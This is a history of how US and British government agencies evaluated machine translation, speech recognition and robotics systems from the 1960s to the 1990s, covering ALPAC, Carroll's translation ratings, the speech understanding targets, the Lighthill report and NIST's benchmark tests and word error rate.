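# Government Efforts to Measure Machine Intelligence Before Large Language Models

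## What governments were trying to measure

From the 1960s on, governments that paid for artificial intelligence research tried to find out how capable the resulting machines were. These machines translated text, recognised speech, drove across rough country, picked out vehicles in infrared images or searched rubble for survivors. Most of the testing was American, and much of it was for the armed forces. Officials had budgets to defend and could not wait for a theory of intelligence. They needed to know whether a contractor's system worked, how it compared with a rival's, and whether to keep paying for it. Governments now test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, through AI safety institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute. The earlier testers worked with very different machines but ran into some of the same problems.

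### Why a funding agency needs a measurement

Research agencies usually know less about the work they fund than the people they pay to do it. Evans and Messina wrote in *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems*, a paper for a US government workshop in 2000, that a sponsor with no agreed way to measure results could not judge whether research met its requirements, or weigh the claims of competing approaches when it planned a new programme. Without a firm record of past accomplishments, it might pay for work that an earlier programme had already done. Potential users had no impartial test reports like those *Consumer Reports* prints for household goods. The paper was a call to action from a division whose job was measurement, and it did not estimate the amount of waste.

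The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, has organised most of its speech and language work around scored tests since 1987. According to a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), this practice began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud". In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) recall that an AI boom had collapsed by then, and hold that no American programme could have won funding in the mid-1980s without an emphasis on evaluation. Their account is a recollection from inside the field, not a budget record, but it is consistent with the abstract.

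A funder also has to decide when to end a project. DARPA still uses the *Heilmeier Catechism*, a list of eight questions left by George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977. Researchers and engineers answer the questions for each proposed programme, including what it will cost, how long it will take and who would care if it succeeded. The eighth question is what the mid-term and final "exams" will be. Since the proposers answer it, they can help choose the tests used to judge their own work.

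DARPA set one such exam itself in Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles (LAGR), an off-road robot navigation programme that began in 2004. According to *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation* (Jackel, Hackett and colleagues, 2007), teams entered the second phase by meeting a fixed standard rather than by beating one another, so all of them might advance, or none. DARPA chose this rule partly because teams that are not competing for a limited number of contracts are more willing to share methods and even code.

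A government buying equipment needs to compare it with a specification. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) describes how the US Army tests software that looks for targets in images. Testers record the true position of every target, then run the software, which assigns a confidence to each object it identifies as a target. Starting with the most confident detections, the testers count a hit when the software's mark is close enough to a real target and a false alarm when it is not. They use the running counts to plot the probability of detection against the rate of false alarms, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They can then compare this curve with the one the weapon system requires.

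These purposes can conflict. A buyer may need to know only that a program failed, while a scientist may also want to know why. Cohen, Dean and colleagues (1994) wrote the *Handbook of Evaluation for the ARPA/Rome Lab Planning Initiative* for a military programme on planning software, whose goals came from government officials, scientists, and users in the armed forces and industry. They offered their methods as a basis for continuing discussion of those goals, which had not been permanently settled.

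### The agencies

Van Atta's *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* recounts that the United States created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958 in reaction to the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite the previous October. The agency added "Defense" to its name in 1972, becoming DARPA, then dropped the word in 1993 and restored it in 1996, so both names appear in the literature. In its robotics programmes, it paid several outside teams to attack the same problem in different ways, so it had to compare them.

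The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the American government's measurement laboratory. Congress established it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, according to NIST's *Is this the same place as the National Bureau of Standards?*, and renamed it in 1988. According to NIST, the 1988 act also gave it the job of helping American industry compete, in addition to its traditional work on measurements, calibration and quality assurance. NIST does not buy weapons, but in several efforts to measure machine intelligence it ran the tests while a military agency paid the developers.

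The Army was both a researcher and a customer. In October 1992 it combined seven laboratories and other research groups into the Army Research Laboratory, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *ARL History*. The seven included the Ballistic Research Laboratory and the Human Engineering Laboratory, according to an official history by Move (1997). The Army's night-vision laboratory became one of the few places in the Defense Department that routinely score target-recognition software, and Ratches lists choosing suppliers as one use of those scores.

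### Demonstrations and evaluations

A demonstration shows what a system can do. The system's builders usually stage it, and nobody scores it against other systems. An evaluation is a test whose rules, scoring method and tester are fixed in advance, so that outsiders can compare the results.

Robotics programmes long relied on demonstrations. Jackel and colleagues complain that testing often meant one large event at the end of a programme, when developers could no longer learn from their mistakes. At worst, the organisers chose conditions that made success likely, and the sponsor learned little about how the machine would behave elsewhere. Jackel and his colleagues were not neutral, because the remedy they recommend is a set of DARPA programmes that Jackel created, but a historian found a similar fault in an earlier DARPA project. Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, writes of a "tyranny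 of the demonstration" over the engineers at Martin Marietta who built the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a self-driving test vehicle of the 1980s. The engineers feared an embarrassing public failure, so they avoided many of the new methods that the same DARPA programme was paying other groups to develop.

In LAGR, DARPA gave each of its eight teams two identical vehicles. The teams sent in their software every month, and a government crew ran it on the same kind of vehicle over a course of about 100 metres. Scored tests can discourage researchers from trying risky ideas if a bad result could end their contract, so DARPA kept the first pass mark low, at 10 percent faster than older software on two of three final tests.

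Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, offers notation that makes the difference between the two kinds of showing more exact. Let $M$ be the set of problems that make up a task, and let $\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$ be the expected performance of system $\pi$ on problem $\mu$. The average performance is then

$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

where $p(\mu)$ is the probability that problem $\mu$ comes up in the test. The best-case performance is simply the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$ for any problem in the set. A research team that picks the problems for its own system can load $p$ towards the ones that suit it, and Hernández-Orallo points out that the supposed average may then really be a best case. A staged demonstration is close to a best case by design. An independent tester takes the choice of $p$ out of the builders' hands.

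### Tasks, abilities and parts

Even an honestly reported average may cover only one task. Hernández-Orallo traces this problem to two definitions of AI. John McCarthy defined it as making intelligent machines, and Marvin Minsky defined it as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Most research follows Minsky's definition, so most evaluations test whether a machine does a particular task well. A machine can pass such a test with extensive built-in knowledge and little or no intelligence. Hernández-Orallo suggests that when the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, one could as well say that its research team beat him with the help of a powerful computer.

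The alternative is to estimate an underlying ability, which nobody can observe directly. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) uses mazes as an example. A performance-oriented tester reports how well a system did on a set of mazes. A capability-oriented tester infers the system's maze-solving ability from how its success varies with the demands of each maze. Two systems that both score 99 percent may differ substantially in ability if the test was too easy to separate them. A sponsor with a single job in mind may not care, if the test resembles the job. But if the sponsor wants to use the machine for something else, a task score alone gives little basis for predicting how well it will do.

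Testers must also decide whether to test a whole system or its parts. Evans and Messina asked whether to test a robot's path planning separately from its perception, and how to allow for what they called "body intelligence". A robot that crosses a rubble pile to reach survivors may succeed more because of its mechanical build than its software. Testing the whole robot shows whether it gets across, but not which component was responsible.

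DARPA deliberately separated walking from perception in Learning Locomotion, a robotics programme that began in 2005. Each of six teams received a small four-legged robot called Little Dog. Cameras around the test area tracked its position, and the control software received a laser scan of the ground, so the software had almost perfect information about the robot's surroundings. This let DARPA compare methods of walking on their own. But a good result did not show whether the robot could find its own footing outdoors, without the cameras.

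### Terms for judging a test

A baseline is a reference system or condition that testers compare a score with. In LAGR, the baseline was software that had been the state of the art in 2004. DARPA ran it on each new course and divided each team's speed by the baseline's speed, so a score of 2 meant the team was twice as fast as the baseline on that course. This partly corrected for differences in difficulty between courses. At the end of the first phase, the eight teams scored between 1.2 and 2.2, and all of them passed.

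Gaming a test means doing well on it by exploiting its features without having the ability it is meant to measure. A Little Dog team could have scripted every footstep for a terrain board it already knew, so DARPA kept new boards back until the test and usually turned or tilted those it had to reuse. Evans and Messina saw that a fixed testbed invites solutions tailored to it, but that it is hard to see how anyone could reproduce a result without one.

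Testers can keep test data from developers to prevent them from fitting a system to it. Such data is called sequestered or blind data. In 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests AI models on blind data in a closed environment, to reduce the risk that the models were trained on the test material. But testers must still decide which material belongs in the test. In target recognition, Ratches reports, government evaluators and industrial developers regularly dispute whether the chosen images represent the conditions in which the software will be used.

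That dispute is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. When Army researchers tested target-recognition software on computer-generated images instead of real ones, it detected targets at about the same rate but produced a very different rate of false alarms. The artificial images were therefore a poor test of how well the software rejected false targets. The researchers suspected that the backgrounds caused the difference, because false alarms arise there.

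A technology readiness level (TRL) is a grade from 1 to 9 for how close a technology is to use in the field. Stan Sadin of NASA conceived a seven-level version in 1974. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, the levels had no formal definitions until 1989, and the agency moved to nine levels in the 1990s. At level 1, somebody has proposed a practical use for a scientific finding. The US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Readiness Levels* places laboratory demonstrations at around level 4. At level 9, the technology works as part of a complete system in its intended environment.

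NASA's example of level 9 is the space shuttle's fuel cells. An idea for a major improvement to them would start at level 1, because the scale measures how mature a technology is, not how well it performs. According to Heder (2017), the US Defense Department became obliged in 1999 to use the scale when buying weapons. Heder also warns that, without guides for each discipline, the levels lead to confusion and abuse in bids for European Union funds. AI can be hard to grade on this scale. In target recognition, for example, any change in the target or its background can alter the software's answer, so a system that seems ready in one landscape may not be ready in the next.

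### Three questions for every case

Efforts as different as a speech test and a vehicle race can be compared by asking what the test measured, who controlled it, and who used the result. In the Army's tests of target-recognition software, the testers measured detections against false alarms on a chosen set of images. A government laboratory controlled the test, often over developers' objections to the choice of images, and officials could use the result to pick a supplier. In LAGR, DARPA measured speed relative to the baseline, controlled the courses and the vehicles, and used the scores to decide which teams would go on to the second phase. The developers also used the results, because DARPA gave them complete logs of the test runs, from which they could recreate the conditions and find where their software had gone wrong.

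## The reviews of machine translation and speech understanding, 1964–1976

By the early 1960s, the US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had funded research on machine translation, mostly from Russian into English, for about a decade. Experts disagreed strongly about whether the work had a future. At the agencies' request, the National Academy of Sciences appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its members included linguists, a psychologist and an AI researcher. Two others, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation. Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996) reports that both had given it up after becoming disillusioned with its progress.

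ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) held that research on machine translation could deserve funding either as good science or because it would soon cut costs or meet a practical need. The committee decided that the agencies had mostly funded it for practical reasons, so it studied the whole business of translation, including who needed it and what it cost. It defined machine translation strictly, as a computer turning a text into a useful text in another language with no human translator or editor involved. By that definition, nobody had yet machine-translated general scientific writing. After eight years of work, a Georgetown University project had needed human editors to make its 1962 output usable, and the edited version cost more than ordinary translation and took slightly longer.

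### Carroll's rating experiment

The committee found that the government had no reliable way to measure the quality of human or machine translations. John Carroll, the committee's psychologist, tried to develop one. ALPAC's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966), an appendix to the main report, summarises his experiment, and Carroll (1966) gives the details in a journal paper with the same title.

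Carroll reasoned that a translation can fail by being hard to read, or by reading well but conveying the wrong meaning. To measure intelligibility, he sorted about 200 translated sentences into nine piles that looked evenly spaced in quality, then wrote a description of each pile. A sentence that scores 9 reads like ordinary text, one that scores 5 conveys the general idea only after considerable study, and one that scores 1 can't be understood even with study.

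Carroll measured fidelity indirectly. A rater studied the translated sentence, then read the original and scored how much information it added, from 0 (the original contained less than the translation) to 9 (it changed or reversed the meaning). Carroll called this measure informativeness. A high score meant a poor translation, because the rater had missed a lot by reading only the translation.

The test material came from a Russian book about cybernetics, *Machine and Thought*. Carroll compared six English versions: one careful published translation, two quick human translations, and three machine translations. He drew 144 sentences at random from four passages and made six sets, each containing every sentence once. He rotated the six translations among the sets so that no rater saw two versions of the same sentence. Three raters judged each set after an hour's training. They knew that machines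 had produced some of the sentences, but not which ones.

Carroll ran the whole procedure twice, with 18 raters each time. The first group were Harvard science students who knew no Russian and judged informativeness using a specially prepared English version of the original. The second group could read Russian and used the original. All 36 raters timed their reading with a stopwatch.

Among the raters without Russian, the careful translation averaged 8.30 for intelligibility, and the quick ones averaged 8.21 and 7.36. The computer translations averaged 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73, and their sentences took about twice as long to read and rate. Carroll published enough statistics to check how firm these differences are. Let $\sigma^2_{TP}$ be the variance that arises because a translation suits some passages better than others, $\sigma^2_{TS}$ the same for sentences, and $\sigma^2_e$ the remaining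 variance, which reflects disagreement among raters. With 4 passages, 144 sentences and 432 ratings for each translation, the standard error of the difference between two translations is

$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{TP}}{4}+\frac{\sigma^2_{TS}}{144}+\frac{\sigma^2_e}{432}\right)}$$

With Carroll's estimates of 0.078, 0.793 and 1.413, the standard error is about 0.24 points. The worst human translation beat the best computer translation by 1.64 points, or nearly seven standard errors. The two better computer programs were 0.22 points apart, less than one standard error, so the test could not distinguish between them.

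Carroll's average scores for intelligibility and informativeness almost always gave the same ranking, but the two could differ on single sentences. One Russian sentence meant that by no means every machine may be called an automaton. The careful human translator had written, "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton." Raters without Russian gave this 8.33 for intelligibility, but the correct version then scored 5.67 for informativeness because it corrected their understanding. One computer produced "by far not every machine is called automatic machine", which was harder to read but closer to the Russian. It scored 7.00 for intelligibility, and the correct version then scored 2.00 for informativeness.

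Carroll showed raters each sentence without its neighbours and left out sentences containing formulas or tables, so his scores are a poor guide to how well a physicist could use a whole machine-translated article. The committee had better evidence from a reading test by the American Institutes for Research. People could learn something from raw computer output in physics, but they read it 21 percent more slowly and scored 29 percent lower on comprehension than people who read human translations. Human editing of the output reduced these gaps to 11 and 13 percent.

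### Cost, need and the loss of funding

The Air Force ran a translation service in Ohio in which human editors corrected computer output. The service cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for its own translators and $33 for outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service, a federal translation office, charged $16 per 1,000 English words. These prices were not strictly comparable. The $36 excluded overheads and equipment costs, while the contractors' price included their overheads, so the real gap between the two was wider. The machine service was also slow, taking an average of 109 days per document, while the federal office promised 50 pages in 15 days. Editing and assembling the final document accounted for over 70 percent of the cost, so a faster computer would have saved little.

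The committee also found no shortage of translators. The federal office had about 4,000 under contract and used some 300 of them in an average month. "There is no emergency in the field of translation," the members wrote, adding that a pressing need might have changed their attitude. They recommended supporting the computational study of language as a science and looking for practical ways to make human translation faster and cheaper. Better methods of evaluation came first on their list of practical work. They also liked computer-made glossaries. In a West German military trial, translators took 66 percent longer on average without one.

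The committee printed samples of recent computer output beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM, such as "TNT is produced from coal." The older sentences were easier to read, and members called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that the comparison was unfair because the 1954 program handled only a small, restricted set of sentences, while the later systems worked on unprepared text and two of them were still prototypes. He is right that the samples don't measure ten years' progress, since the 1954 demonstration, like most staged ones, was close to a best case.

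According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and convinced other scientists that the whole idea had failed. But projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had already ended in 1962, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963. A few projects survived the report, including one at Wayne State University that lasted until 1972 and one at the University of Texas that lasted until 1975.

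Before publication, officials at the Academy feared that readers would take the report as a call to end all research on language by computer, which Pierce had not wanted. They asked him for a separate statement of what the science needed, and he proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year, spread over four or five centres.

Critics have complained mainly that the committee considered only the needs of American scientists and government agencies, and in practice only translation from Russian. Hutchins thinks this focus overlooked commerce and industry and set back American work on other languages while work continued in Europe and Japan. He also disputes the committee's much-quoted figure of $20 million spent on machine translation and related work over ten years. That total included the committee's own costs, research abroad and probably a good deal of computer equipment. He estimates that spending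 on American machine translation research was nearer $12 or $13 million.

The committee also used evidence about editing selectively. In its own trial, eight translators found correcting computer output harder than translating, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, but the main text quoted at length a translator who had found such editing a waste of time. Hutchins still accepts that the quality of the output was poor and did not justify the money spent.

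### Pierce's attack on speech recognition

In 1969 Pierce turned to speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* entitled "Whither Speech Recognition?". This time he wrote without a committee and had no experiment to report. A short Japanese retrospective by Furui (古井, 2015), also titled *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises the letter. Pierce argued that people catch little of what others say and fill in the rest from memory and expectation. On a noisy train, native English speakers can follow a conversation that a foreigner fluent in English cannot. He concluded that a general speech recogniser would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, and that anything less would have very few uses.

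He was harsher about the researchers. He wrote that they had spent a great deal of money and learned nothing basic or certain, because they were collecting experiences rather than doing experiments. He also wrote, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor." Furui says that Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research as a result, and resumed it only some years later, when a researcher visited from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

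Pierce's complaint about method was partly fair because results in the field were often obscure. His argument from human hearing was weaker for machines built for a narrow task. If a computer only has to handle questions about a file of documents, its designers can build in most of the knowledge a listener would need to guess the words.

### The speech understanding targets

ARPA funded work on machines of this kind. In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended a five-year Speech Understanding Research programme with numerical targets. A system should accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers, in a quiet room with a good microphone and only slight adjustment for each voice. It should handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with an artificial grammar and a task that limited what people would say. It should misunderstand fewer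 than 10 percent of sentences and take no more than a few times as long to process them as the speaker took to say them, on a computer running 100 million instructions per second.

Several members of the group that set these targets later worked towards them or judged the results. Raj Reddy led the work at Carnegie Mellon, and Dennis Klatt published a review of the finished project in 1977.

*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reproduces the final results of September 1976. Carnegie Mellon built two systems, Harpy and Hearsay-II. Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company, built a third, HWIM, and the System Development Corporation (SDC) built a fourth. SRI International had a fifth, but ran it only with simulated word recognition.

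| | 1971 target | Harpy | Hearsay-II | HWIM | SDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | many | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Sentences tested | – | 184 | 22 | 124 | 54 |
| Task | limited | document retrieval | document retrieval | travel planning | data retrieval |
| Vocabulary (words) | 1,000 | 1,011 | 1,011 | 1,097 | 1,000 |
| Branching factor | – | 33 | 33 and 46 | 196 | 105 |
| Semantic error | under 10% | 5% | 9% and 26% | 56% | 76% |
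| Million instructions per second of speech | about 300 | 28 | 85 | 500 | 92 |

The branching factor is the average number of words that the grammar allows at each point in a sentence. Semantic error is the share of sentences that the system misunderstood. The testers counted a sentence as understood if Hearsay-II produced the same database query as it would have from a perfect transcript, so it could get a word wrong and still pass. In a slightly later test, Hearsay-II got at least one word wrong in 19 percent of sentences but misunderstood only 9 percent.

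Harpy made fewer errors than the target allowed and used about a tenth of the permitted computing. Reddy told a conference the following year that this was one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. His paper appears in NASA's *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (1977).

### Whether Harpy understood speech

Before Harpy could be used, a program took 13 hours to combine the grammar, the vocabulary and the possible pronunciations of each word into one network of 15,000 points. Every path through the network was a sentence that the grammar allowed. When somebody spoke, Harpy compared the sounds with the network from left to right, dropped the paths that scored much worse than the best one, and chose the best match at the end. It could not recognise a sentence outside the network. Erman and colleagues, who had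 built its rival, thought this an excellent design for a simple, tightly restricted language but expected trouble with richer ones.

Whether such a machine understands speech depends on how broadly "understand" is defined. Harpy met the study group's targets legitimately, since they called for an artificial grammar and a limited task. But the targets did not specify how hard the grammar should be, so one team could meet the 1,000-word vocabulary requirement with a grammar that left its machine far fewer choices than another's. HWIM's grammar allowed about six times as many words at each point as Harpy's, so program quality alone cannot explain the gap between HWIM's 56 percent error rate and Harpy's 5 percent.

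Erman and colleagues report that there was "no agreed-upon method for calibrating these differences", and their own experiments show why a simple adjustment would fail. They ran Hearsay-II with several vocabularies and grammars and counted how many words could follow at each point in the test sentences. The error was 11.8 percent in a version with an average of 36 possible words, but 20.6 percent in one with an average of only 17. The grammar with the higher average concentrated its choices in a few places, which made it easier than the average suggested.

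Only Harpy and Hearsay-II were given the same test on the same material, so only their results can be compared directly. Even so, Hearsay-II's 9 percent was two misunderstood sentences out of 22, and a third error would have put it over the limit. Reddy, in the NASA volume, gives 16 percent for the same simple grammar on about 100 sentences of training data. Harpy's result is firmer evidence because it rests on 184 sentences from five speakers. But Harpy's error rate on spoken digits rose from 2 to 7 percent without templates tuned to the speaker, and to 11 percent over the telephone.

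ARPA ended the programme in 1976. Holmes (1992), in *Natural Language Processing in Speech Understanding Systems*, reports a later view that the programme had contributed more to AI than to speech science. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the agency, revived speech funding in the mid-1980s.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council judged AI without a test, by asking James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, for a personal assessment. The council published his assessment in 1973 as *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*. Lighthill divided the research into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain, and attempts to connect the two, chiefly by building robots. He saw some value in the automation and the brain studies but very little in the robots. He argued that methods which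 worked on small problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively.

The council printed replies in the same volume, including one from the psychologist Stuart Sutherland, who defended the robot work as basic research. In a review the following year, John McCarthy argued that Lighthill's categories had left out AI itself, the study of how problems can be solved, whether by people or machines. Both Lighthill and his critics were offering expert opinion, and they had not agreed in advance on a result that would settle the dispute. British support for AI shrank, and large-scale funding returned only with the government's Alvey programme in 1983.

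## NIST's scored tests of speech and language systems, from 1987

Most contractors in ARPA's speech programme of the 1970s chose their own tasks and grammars. When DARPA returned to speech in the mid-1980s, it set the same task, data and scoring rule for everyone. This approach, with results compared at regular intervals, became known as the common task method.

Accounts differ on who thought of the scored tests. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history based partly on interviews, credit Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small speech budget. In 1985 he proposed a competition in which entrants would transcribe recordings they had not seen. The winner would get the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. Charles Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, organised the first competition in 1987. Church (2017),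 in *Emerging trends*, credits Wayne and calls his emphasis on evaluation "glamour-and-deceit-proof", an allusion to Pierce's attack on the field. The two accounts are compatible if Sears had the idea and Wayne turned it into a programme.

David Pallett's group at the National Bureau of Standards, soon to become NIST, ran the tests. It helped design and distribute the recordings, chose the test material and analysed the results. DARPA controlled the agenda. Pallett writes in *NIST-DARPA Interagency Agreement* that his group ran tests "as required by the DARPA Program Manager and Coordinating Committee".

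### The test of March 1987

The first test used a corpus called Resource Management, made up of spoken queries to a naval database, such as "Are there fourteen ships at sea". Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) used some 950 patterns and a vocabulary of about 1,000 words to write about 2,800 sentences, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them. About half the recordings were for training systems and the rest for testing them.

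*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes two sets of withheld recordings. The set for speaker-independent systems, which had to recognize voices they had not trained on, contained ten sentences from each of ten people. The set for speaker-dependent systems, which had already trained on the speaker's voice, contained 25 sentences from each of four people. The original plan called for 1,200 recordings in each set, but the participants settled for 100 because computers were so slow.

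The bureau sent the recordings to BBN and Carnegie Mellon in the last week of February. Each site ran its own system on its own computers, with and without a grammar that limited the possible word sequences. Each site had to process all 100 sentences and couldn't leave out any that its system rejected. The rules also barred developers from tuning a system by running it repeatedly on the test material.

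Three "live talkers" then visited both sites to show how the systems performed in conditions closer to a demonstration. Each read 30 sentences into the same model of headset microphone that Texas Instruments had used. Two were supposed to wait for the machine to recognise each sentence before reading the next. After half an hour the machines had processed only three to five sentences, so the visitors read the rest for later processing.

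A sentence counted as correct only if every word in it was correct. Sites also had to report the percentage of spoken words that their systems recognised. To make the word counts comparable, Pallett's group set conventions that treated "Hong Kong" as one word and the year 1987 as three. But each site could use its own scoring software and did not have to report how many extra words its system produced. By early 1989 the group had written a standard scoring program.

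The test recordings were secret, but both sites had the complete list of sentences from which Pallett's group drew the test at random. Some of their grammars matched that list, which gave those systems an advantage they would lose as soon as a naval officer phrased a question differently.

BBN's narrow win over Carnegie Mellon in the 1987 test, as Koch and Peterson present it, is weak evidence that statistical methods recognized speech better than hand-written rules. BBN used a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another and how each is likely to appear in the signal. Carnegie Mellon used hand-written rules. BBN reported results for a speaker-dependent system, while Carnegie Mellon reported about a month later on a speaker-independent one, using a different set of recordings. The speaker-independent set held only 836 words, so at an error rate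 of 10 percent the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way, even if the errors were independent of one another. Koch and Peterson report that the statistical approach won decisively the following year, and Carnegie Mellon's own switch to hidden Markov models is even better evidence for it.

### Word error rate

The standard score soon became the word error rate. A program lines up the machine's output with a correct transcript so as to need the fewest corrections, then counts the substituted words ($S$), the deleted words ($D$) and the inserted words ($I$). If the speaker said $N$ words, the rate is

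$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N} \times 100\%$$

Suppose someone says "list all cruisers in the gulf and their fleet identifications" and the machine returns "list all the cruisers in gulf and their fleet identification". The machine has inserted "the" before "cruisers", deleted "the" before "gulf" and substituted "identification" for "identifications". Three errors in ten spoken words give an error rate of 30 percent. But the machine recognised eight of the ten words correctly, so a developer could report 80 percent correct, a figure that leaves out the insertion.

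The word error rate can exceed 100 percent because every extra word the machine inserts counts as an error, but the total is divided only by the number of words spoken. If ten words are spoken, a recogniser that gets them all wrong and adds two more scores 120 percent. One that outputs nothing makes ten deletions and scores 100 percent. This happened in 1992, when a Canadian group entered an incomplete system that in effect rejected every utterance.

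The measure counts every word equally, so a missing "not" is penalized no more than a missing "the". It is crude but easy to compute, and two testers using the same transcript and conventions will get the same number.

### From naval queries to telephone calls

According to *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997), the error rates of speaker-independent systems on Resource Management fell from roughly 20 percent to 3.6 percent in about four years. These systems used a simple grammar with a perplexity of 60. Perplexity measures how hard it is to guess the next word. If a language model gives a test text of $n$ words the probability $P$, its perplexity is $P^{-1/n}$. A model that assigns equal probability to 1,000 words at every point has a perplexity of 1,000. Perplexity is a better guide to difficulty than the average branching factors of the 1970s because it uses the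 probabilities of the words actually spoken.

By February 1991 the test was becoming less able to distinguish the best systems. *Session 2* (Pallett, 1991) reports word error rates from 3.6 to 9.7 percent, but the best system, from Carnegie Mellon, did not differ significantly from two BBN systems in sentence error rate. Participants disagreed about whether the task was still useful. Hy Murveit of SRI thought that progress depended on how much information researchers could "tease out" of 3,990 training sentences. Richard Schwartz of BBN objected that scores were still steadily improving. The last Resource Management test took place in September 1992.

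DARPA had already introduced a harder task, the Air Travel Information System (ATIS), in which people asked for flight information in their own words, so developers had to deal with hesitations and false starts. One speaker in the 1991 test said "uh" 24 times in 12 sentences, and the error rate for that speaker was 50 percent. Murveit put the current error rate at close to 15 percent even without the two worst speakers. By November 1992 BBN had reached an error rate of 4.3 percent on questions that the database could answer.

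ATIS also tested whether a machine gave the right answer. Until 1993, NIST counted a wrong answer as two errors and a refusal to answer as one. If a system's chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected penalty of $2(1-p)$, so the system should answer only when $p$ is above one half. In 1993 DARPA's programme manager made wrong answers and refusals count the same. The expected penalty for answering became $1-p$, and the penalty for refusing was 1, so guessing never raised the expected penalty. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1994) report in *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* that most developers appeared to change their strategy, and their systems made little use of "No Answer". Any difference in refusal rates before and after 1993 would therefore partly reflect the change in scoring.

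NIST tested dictation with sentences read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. The new corpus used ordinary written English and had a far larger vocabulary than Resource Management. *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1993) reports a lowest error rate of 5.3 percent with a 5,000-word vocabulary, or 6.9 percent with the standard language model that every site had to use. The lowest error rate on the 20,000-word test was 15.2 percent. With other microphones, error rates on the 5,000-word material ranged from 17.7 to 38.9 percent.

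Some developers had declined to report results for those other microphones, although DARPA's managers particularly wanted them. In December 1992 NIST therefore tried a "stress test" using 320 recordings, without disclosing beforehand what kind they would be. Contractors had to freeze their systems before they received the recordings. LIMSI, a French volunteer group, declined to take part. The change of microphone had less effect on systems whose developers had worked on noise, but the test had too few speakers to settle most comparisons.

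In the next year's tests, each site had to take at least one of two "hub" tests, with a standard language model and standard training data, and could then choose among "spokes" that dealt with problems such as noise and foreign accents. This answered a complaint by John Makhoul of BBN, who had said in 1991 that "too many uncontrolled variables" made comparisons useless. LIMSI had the lowest error rate on the main hub test, though not significantly lower than Cambridge University's. Three of the ten speakers accounted for unusually many errors, and all three talked fast, at 165 to 175 words a minute.

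NIST looked for significant differences by comparing two systems on the same stretches of speech. If $Z_i$ is the number of errors one system makes on stretch $i$ minus the number the other makes, the test statistic is

$$W = \frac{\bar{Z}}{s_Z/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{Z}$ is the average difference, $s_Z$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of stretches. Comparing the systems on identical speech removes much of the variation that comes from some sentences being harder than others. It does not make up for a shortage of speakers, and Pallett and his colleagues wrote that larger tests would have been more informative.

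The hardest material was Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations on assigned topics such as credit cards. Lippmann gives an early error rate near 67 percent, which fell to roughly 40 percent by 1996. In one experiment, people held a conversation and later read a transcript of it aloud. The machine got 52.6 percent of the words wrong in the conversation and 28.8 percent in the reading. The words were the same, so the way people spoke in conversation caused much of the difficulty.

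DARPA and NIST had good reasons to keep making the task harder. A test on which the leaders are tied cannot guide funding, and there was no demand for a recogniser limited to 1,000 words about ships. But each change meant that new scores could not be compared directly with earlier ones. Even within one task, the perplexity of comparable ATIS questions rose from 18 to 22 between June 1990 and February 1991, and participants warned that this complicated any claim about progress.

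### Machines against human listeners

Lippmann put the falling error rates in perspective by collecting results for people on the same or similar material.

| Material | Best machine error | Human error |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits (whole string wrong) | 0.72% | 0.009% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 5% | 1.6% |
| Resource Management, with grammar | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Resource Management, without grammar | 17% | 2% |
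| Business news, good microphone | 6.6% | about 0.4% |
| Business news, cheap microphone | about 24% | 0.8% |
| Telephone conversation | 43% | 4% |

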